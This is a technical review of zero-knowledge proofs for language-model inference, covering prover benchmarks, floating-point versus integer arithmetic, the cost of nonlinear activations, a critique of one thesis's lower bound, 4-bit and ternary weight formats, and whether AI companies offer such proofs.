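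The fastest proofs of large models run on graphics processors. Solberg compares them by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM, an earlier prover that hides the weights, took 30.2 picoseconds for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. Solberg's own system, Sable, took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for Qwen2.5-32B, 40 to 64 times less. Sable is faster partly because its newer graphics processor has 3.5 times as many cores, and partly because it doesn't hide the weights. But FlashProve, which does hide them, took 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter.

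The next table gives the reported times. Where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the table includes both numbers.

| Model and text | Prover | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | Jolt Atlas | laptop (MacBook Pro M3) | 14 s |
| GPT-2, length not stated | zkGPT | 16-core processor | 21.8 s |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | zkGPT | 192-core machine | 147.7 s |
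| Llama-3 8B | zkPyTorch | one processor core | 150 s per token |
| Llama-2 13B, 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | one graphics processor (A100) | 803 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Sable | one graphics processor | 92.5 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion active) | FlashProve | one graphics processor (H100) | 111 tokens per second, in batches |

Developers measured most of these times themselves, and other people's runs can be slower. When Xia and colleagues ran the public version of zkLLM on 2,048 tokens, one layer took 47.8 seconds, though they used synthetic weights and a different version of the same graphics card. At that rate, a model with 32 layers would take about 1,530 seconds, nearly twice the 803 seconds that zkLLM's developers reported for a model with 40 layers.

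Models that use only some of their parameters for each token aren't always faster to prove. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about a tenth of its parameters, but Solberg's proofs took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve's proofs of Llama 4 Maverick. Sable still had to commit to all 30.5 billion weights and prove the attention layers, which don't shrink when the model uses fewer weights.

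Most of these benchmarks prove the processing of a given text. A commercial model also has hidden instructions and, increasingly, hidden reasoning. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) includes both in a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. The proof covered 11 tokens of hidden instructions, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. Generating the response took 3.84 seconds, while proving it took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,009 times as long. Verification took 12 seconds. This overhead is still much lower than that of general-purpose proofs, which *Jolt Atlas* puts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

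A provider could save time by proving only part of each run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the run and then proves a sample of the layers, which makes Llama-2-70B feasible for a modified version of DeepProve. This gives a weaker guarantee than proving every layer. A provider that falsifies one of the model's 80 layers and has to prove eight chosen at random escapes detection 90% of the time. The provider must also be unable to predict the sample, or it could repeat the run until the sample leaves out the false layer. A real deployment would therefore need an outside source of randomness, which the published proofs didn't use.

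*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* saves even more time by giving up most of the cryptographic guarantee. A provider commits to all the values in a run, then reveals a few of them and the weights that connect them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different values.

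### Can a proof cover floating-point inference?

Almost all of these systems prove an integer version of the model. Allen and colleagues warn that ezkl and DeepProve can therefore give different outputs from the ordinary model. Solberg calls Sable's proofs "bit-exact" because Sable specifies every rounding step, so each input has only one correct output. That output still comes from an integer function and may not match a floating-point run of the same model.

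*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains that the standard way to prove floating-point arithmetic is to turn it into a circuit of individual bits, whose size grows quickly with the precision. Such proofs take far longer than integer ones, as Yoon and colleagues estimated for Qwen2.5-14B.

ZIP, by Riasi and colleagues, directly supports standard 64-bit floating-point numbers (IEEE-754 double precision), according to *Range-Arithmetic* (2025). Another approach proves only that a result is approximately correct, so the circuit doesn't have to reproduce every rounding step.

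A proof of approximate correctness may suit deployed models better than an exact floating-point proof. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders depending on the batch size and the software, so an honest company can get slightly different results from the same model. An exact proof would require the company to fix the order of additions. An approximate proof could tolerate these differences, but a dishonest company could use that tolerance to change close decisions, such as which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next.

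### How much could a friendlier activation still save?

If nonlinear steps take a share *s* of the proving time, replacing them can make the proof at most 1/(1 − *s*) times faster, even if the replacement takes no time. With a share of 20%, for example, the limit is 1.25. If the replacement takes a fraction *c* as long as the original steps, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s* + *cs*). At a share of 20%, a replacement that takes half as long makes the proof 1.11 times faster.

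The limit varies widely between systems. The table applies the formula to timings from DeepProve; *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers language models with just over a billion parameters; and PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system for proving robustness.

| What is proved | Part removed | Share of time | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens (DeepProve) | tables for GeLU and the exponential | 1.3 of 103 s, or 1.3% | 1.01× |
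| Models with over 1 billion parameters, 512 tokens (*zkLLMPoT*) | activations in feed-forward layers | 3–5 of 41–59 s, or 5–12% | 1.05–1.14× |
| The same | softmax | 56–64% | 2.3–2.8× |
| Robustness of a network with 20 neurons per hidden layer (PANDA) | all lookups | 43.6 of 45.1 s, or 97% | 30× |
| Robustness of a network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer (PANDA) | all lookups | 66.1 of 107.0 s, or 62% | 2.6× |

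The GPT-2 figure probably understates the potential saving, because the 1.3 seconds cover the tables and may leave out other work on the nonlinear steps, such as committing to their results. The timings in *zkLLMPoT* are a better guide because they cover whole operations. They suggest that replacing the activations in a language model's feed-forward layers, as most projects on polynomial activations do, would speed up its proof by at most 14%.

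In those models, a designer would gain much more from simplifying softmax than from simplifying the activation. Softmax applies to every pair of tokens in every attention head, which means 8.4 million values per layer for 32 heads and 512 tokens, while the number of activations grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the quadratic replacement for softmax in *MPCFormer* still has a division and needs retraining, so the actual gain would be well below the limit.

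One of the two causes of PANDA's much larger share is that the network with 20 neurons per layer is so small that fixed overheads take up most of the time. The larger network has 114 times as many weights (1.86 million, compared with about 16,000), but the time for lookups rises only from 43.6 to 66.1 seconds, while the time for matrix products rises from 0.35 to 8.5 seconds. The lookups' share therefore shrinks as the network grows, and the fixed part would be insignificant in a model the size of GPT-2.

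Many of PANDA's lookups also have nothing to do with the activation function. PANDA carries bounds from layer to layer and has to treat them differently for positive and negative weights, so the prover uses lookups to split each weight matrix by sign, as well as to check every rescaling. A network with squared activations would still need both kinds of lookup, so switching from ReLU to squares could not make this proof anywhere near 30 times faster.

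In a few systems, the formula gives too low a limit because removing the nonlinear steps also reduces other work. In ezkl, for instance, a long lookup table can double the size of the whole circuit, so shortening the table can save more than the table's own share. The formula can also give too high a limit. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a transformer layer by layer, took about 6.3 seconds to prove a feed-forward layer whether the model was 64 or 768 values wide, because its circuit has a fixed number of rows and a smaller model leaves some of them empty.

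Better lookup methods are also making proof-friendly activations less useful. For example, ZKTorch uses a lookup method whose proving time doesn't depend on table length. Such a method might largely eliminate the jump that Yoon and colleagues saw between 16-bit and 24-bit tables, though preparing a long table would still take time and memory. *Jolt Atlas* instead splits large tables into parts that the prover never has to store in full.

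### Is there a minimum price for nonlinear steps?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims to prove that nonlinear steps take a lot of work for every possible prover, but its argument has several serious errors. If the claim were true, network designers would have a lasting reason to avoid these steps. The thesis states that a proof of *n* ReLUs must have a length of at least the order of *n* log *p*, where *p* is the size of the field. It puts the resulting "non-linearity tax" at 147 times the work of a linear operation and concludes that only removing nonlinear steps can reduce it.

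The theorem doesn't follow from the lemma used to prove it. The lemma gives a minimum length on the order of *nC*/log *p*, where *C* is the number of logic gates needed to compute the function. For ReLU, *C* is proportional to log *p*, so log *p* cancels and the minimum is on the order of *n*. With the 128-bit field in the thesis, this is 128 times smaller than the minimum in the theorem.

The proof of the lemma doesn't work either. It considers a single ReLU and assumes that the result holds for *n* of them, but proof systems save work by handling many operations together. It then constructs a circuit with fewer than *C* log *p* gates, which is supposed to contradict the fact that computing the function takes at least *C* gates. But a circuit can have more than *C* gates and fewer than *C* log *p*, so there is no contradiction.

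Existing lookup methods also appear to need less than the claimed minimum. A prover can split a 128-bit number into eight 16-bit chunks and look up each one in a table with 65,536 entries. Even with several helper values per chunk, this takes a few dozen field elements per ReLU instead of 128, and the table adds almost nothing when a billion ReLUs share it. With more ReLUs, the prover can use a longer table and fewer chunks. If the minimum in the thesis is measured in bits rather than field elements, the claim is true but trivial, because writing down *n* outputs already takes *n* log *p* bits.

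The figure of 147 is an estimate, not a measured minimum. Guo starts with 128, the number of bits in the field, and increases it by estimated overheads of 5%, 8.5% and 3% in turn, which gives 150. Averaging over ReLU and softmax then lowers this to 147, though the thesis doesn't show that step in full. For newer provers with 31-bit fields, the same formula would start at 31, so even by Guo's reasoning a better prover could lower the figure.

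Even if the figure were right, it would matter less than it seems, because it compares one activation with one multiplication, and a neuron with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 multiplications for each activation. If the activation counted as 147 multiplications, it would make up 3.5% of the total, and removing it would speed up the proof by a factor of at most 1.04. Guo instead applies a factor of this size to an entire run, concluding that a 10-second computation would take about 22 minutes with a proof. The theorem also concerns the length of a proof, which doesn't determine how long the proof takes to generate.

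Nonlinear steps take more work than multiplications in many current systems, and Guo's advice to use fewer nonlinear steps is sound for R1CS proofs with public weights. But this difference comes from how those systems work, and it has not been shown to apply to every prover.

### Are released models becoming easier to prove?

Developers have reasons unrelated to proofs for using low precision. Smaller weights take up less memory, and moving weights from memory is often the slowest part of generating text. Several companies have therefore released models with weights of only about four bits, often after training the models to tolerate the rounding.

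OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in the MXFP4 format. Each weight is one of 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a power-of-two scale that it shares with the rest of its block of 32 weights. Doubling the 15 values turns them into integers between −12 and 12, which suit a proof well. The scales make the proof harder, because the same sum can include weights from blocks with different scales.

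The designer can multiply the scales into the weights before committing to the model. Suppose a weight of 1.5 has the scale 2⁻⁷ and a weight of 3 in another block has the scale 2⁻⁵. In units of 2⁻⁸, the scaled weights are the integers 3 and 24. The conversion is exact, but the integers take more bits as the scales in a matrix spread further apart.

This is harmless in a large field but can be a problem in a small one. For a sum of 5,120 products with 8-bit activations, the 31-bit BabyBear field has room for scales that differ by a factor of up to 128. The largest weight is then 12 × 128 = 1,536, and the largest possible sum is 5,120 × 1,536 × 127, or about 999 million, just below the limit of 1.007 billion. If the scales differ by a factor of 256, the sum can overflow.

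Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, uses 4-bit integers for most of its weights. The company used quantization-aware training in the final stage to keep the model accurate. Each group of 32 weights shares a 16-bit floating-point scale. The small integers would help a proof, but the scales are not powers of two, so multiplying them into the weights produces longer integers than in gpt-oss. Rounding the scales could shorten the weights, but it would change the model.

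NVIDIA's NVFP4 format represents the same 15 values as MXFP4 but uses blocks of 16 numbers, each with an 8-bit floating-point scale. NVIDIA has used it for training as well as for finished models. The finer scales improve accuracy but make proofs more complicated. When a chip also stores the activations in this format, it has to choose their scales while the model runs. A list of 5,120 activations has 320 blocks, and the prover has to show that it found the largest value in each block.

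| Format and example | Weights | Scale of the weights | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, gpt-oss | 15 values, equivalent to small integers | power of two for every 32 weights | helps, though the scales lengthen the integers |
| INT4, Kimi K2 Thinking | 4-bit integers | 16-bit floating-point number for every 32 weights | the integers help, but the scales cancel part of the benefit |
| NVFP4 | the same 15 values | 8-bit floating-point number for every 16 weights | similar for the weights; scales for activations add work at run time |
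| Ternary, BitNet b1.58 2B4T | −1, 0 and 1 | one number for the whole matrix | helps most, but the scale of the activations depends on the input |

Small weights solve only part of the problem, because gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking still use 16-bit floating-point activations. The chip multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the results in floating point. An integer proof would have to round the activations too, and they are much more sensitive to rounding than weights. So a company could commit to the exact weights of either model and still prove different calculations from the ones it runs for its customers. As with 8-bit weights, a sum-check prover working in a large field would be almost no faster with the shorter numbers.

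### How good are ternary language models?

Ternary weights suit proofs best of these formats. In April 2025, Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with about 2 billion parameters that it trained on 4 trillion tokens with ternary weights from the start. In Microsoft's technical report, the model averages 54.19 on a range of language, mathematics and coding tests, compared with 55.23 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary model with somewhat fewer parameters and far more training data. Three other ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion parameters average between 43.74 and 48.70.

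Ternary weights therefore need not make a small language model much worse, provided the developer trains the model with them. They also use less memory. Not counting embeddings, BitNet takes about 0.4 gigabytes and Qwen2.5-1.5B takes 2.6. *Bitnet.cpp* reports that dedicated software runs ternary models up to 2.32 times as fast as other low-bit methods, and this speed gives developers a reason to use them that is unrelated to proofs. But these results are for small models. The loss of accuracy at 2 billion parameters may be larger or smaller at about a trillion, the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

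### Does squared ReLU help?

BitNet b1.58 2B4T and NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-4 340B (2024) both use the squared ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. Squared ReLU looks like a step toward the squared activations of SafetyNets, but a prover still has to check the sign of every input.

In the earlier 8-bit example in R1CS, a plain square with rescaling in every layer took 34 constraints and ReLU took 26. Squared ReLU takes 35, because the circuit also has to multiply by the sign digit.

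A designer would therefore gain almost nothing by replacing squared ReLU with a plain square, unless the network is shallow enough to go without rescaling. SwiGLU, the activation in many current language models, contains an exponential, which a circuit has to approximate with a table or a polynomial. Squared ReLU is exact on integers, so using it instead removes one source of disagreement between the proved model and the original. It would save little time, as the shares in *zkLLMPoT* suggest.

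Model designs also change faster than provers. In their survey, Peng and colleagues observe that a new activation, normalization rule or rounding method often needs its own circuit and precision analysis. A new 4-bit format can bring a model closer to integer arithmetic but still leave it without a working prover for some time.

### Does anyone offer these proofs?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a review, found from company documents from May 2026 that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered proofs of inference. Of the 20 ways to monitor or control deployed models in the review, 15 already had some commercial basis. Proofs of inference were in the category "requires R&D", which Ansari estimates is roughly 5 to 10 years away.

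Ansari attributes this to the overhead of making proofs and notes that existing demonstrations cover small models. The point about small models is out of date, since Sable and FlashProve prove models with 32 billion parameters or more. Anthropic, one of the four companies in the review, built FlashProve but demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. FlashProve is also a research prover, still far from a service that customers can buy.

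The overhead remains a serious obstacle. At the 1,009-fold overhead in *FlashProve-Next*, proving one answer in 1,000 would roughly double a company's computing work. Faster provers would reduce that extra work. A company could also make the proofs later on spare machines, as long as it had committed to its answers first.

Companies may also prefer other kinds of evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it ran. It works with floating-point numbers and adds far less computation than a proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's security. Ansari rates this option "near-term", about two to three years away. Google already sells the underlying technology to cloud customers, though not as part of its service for running models.
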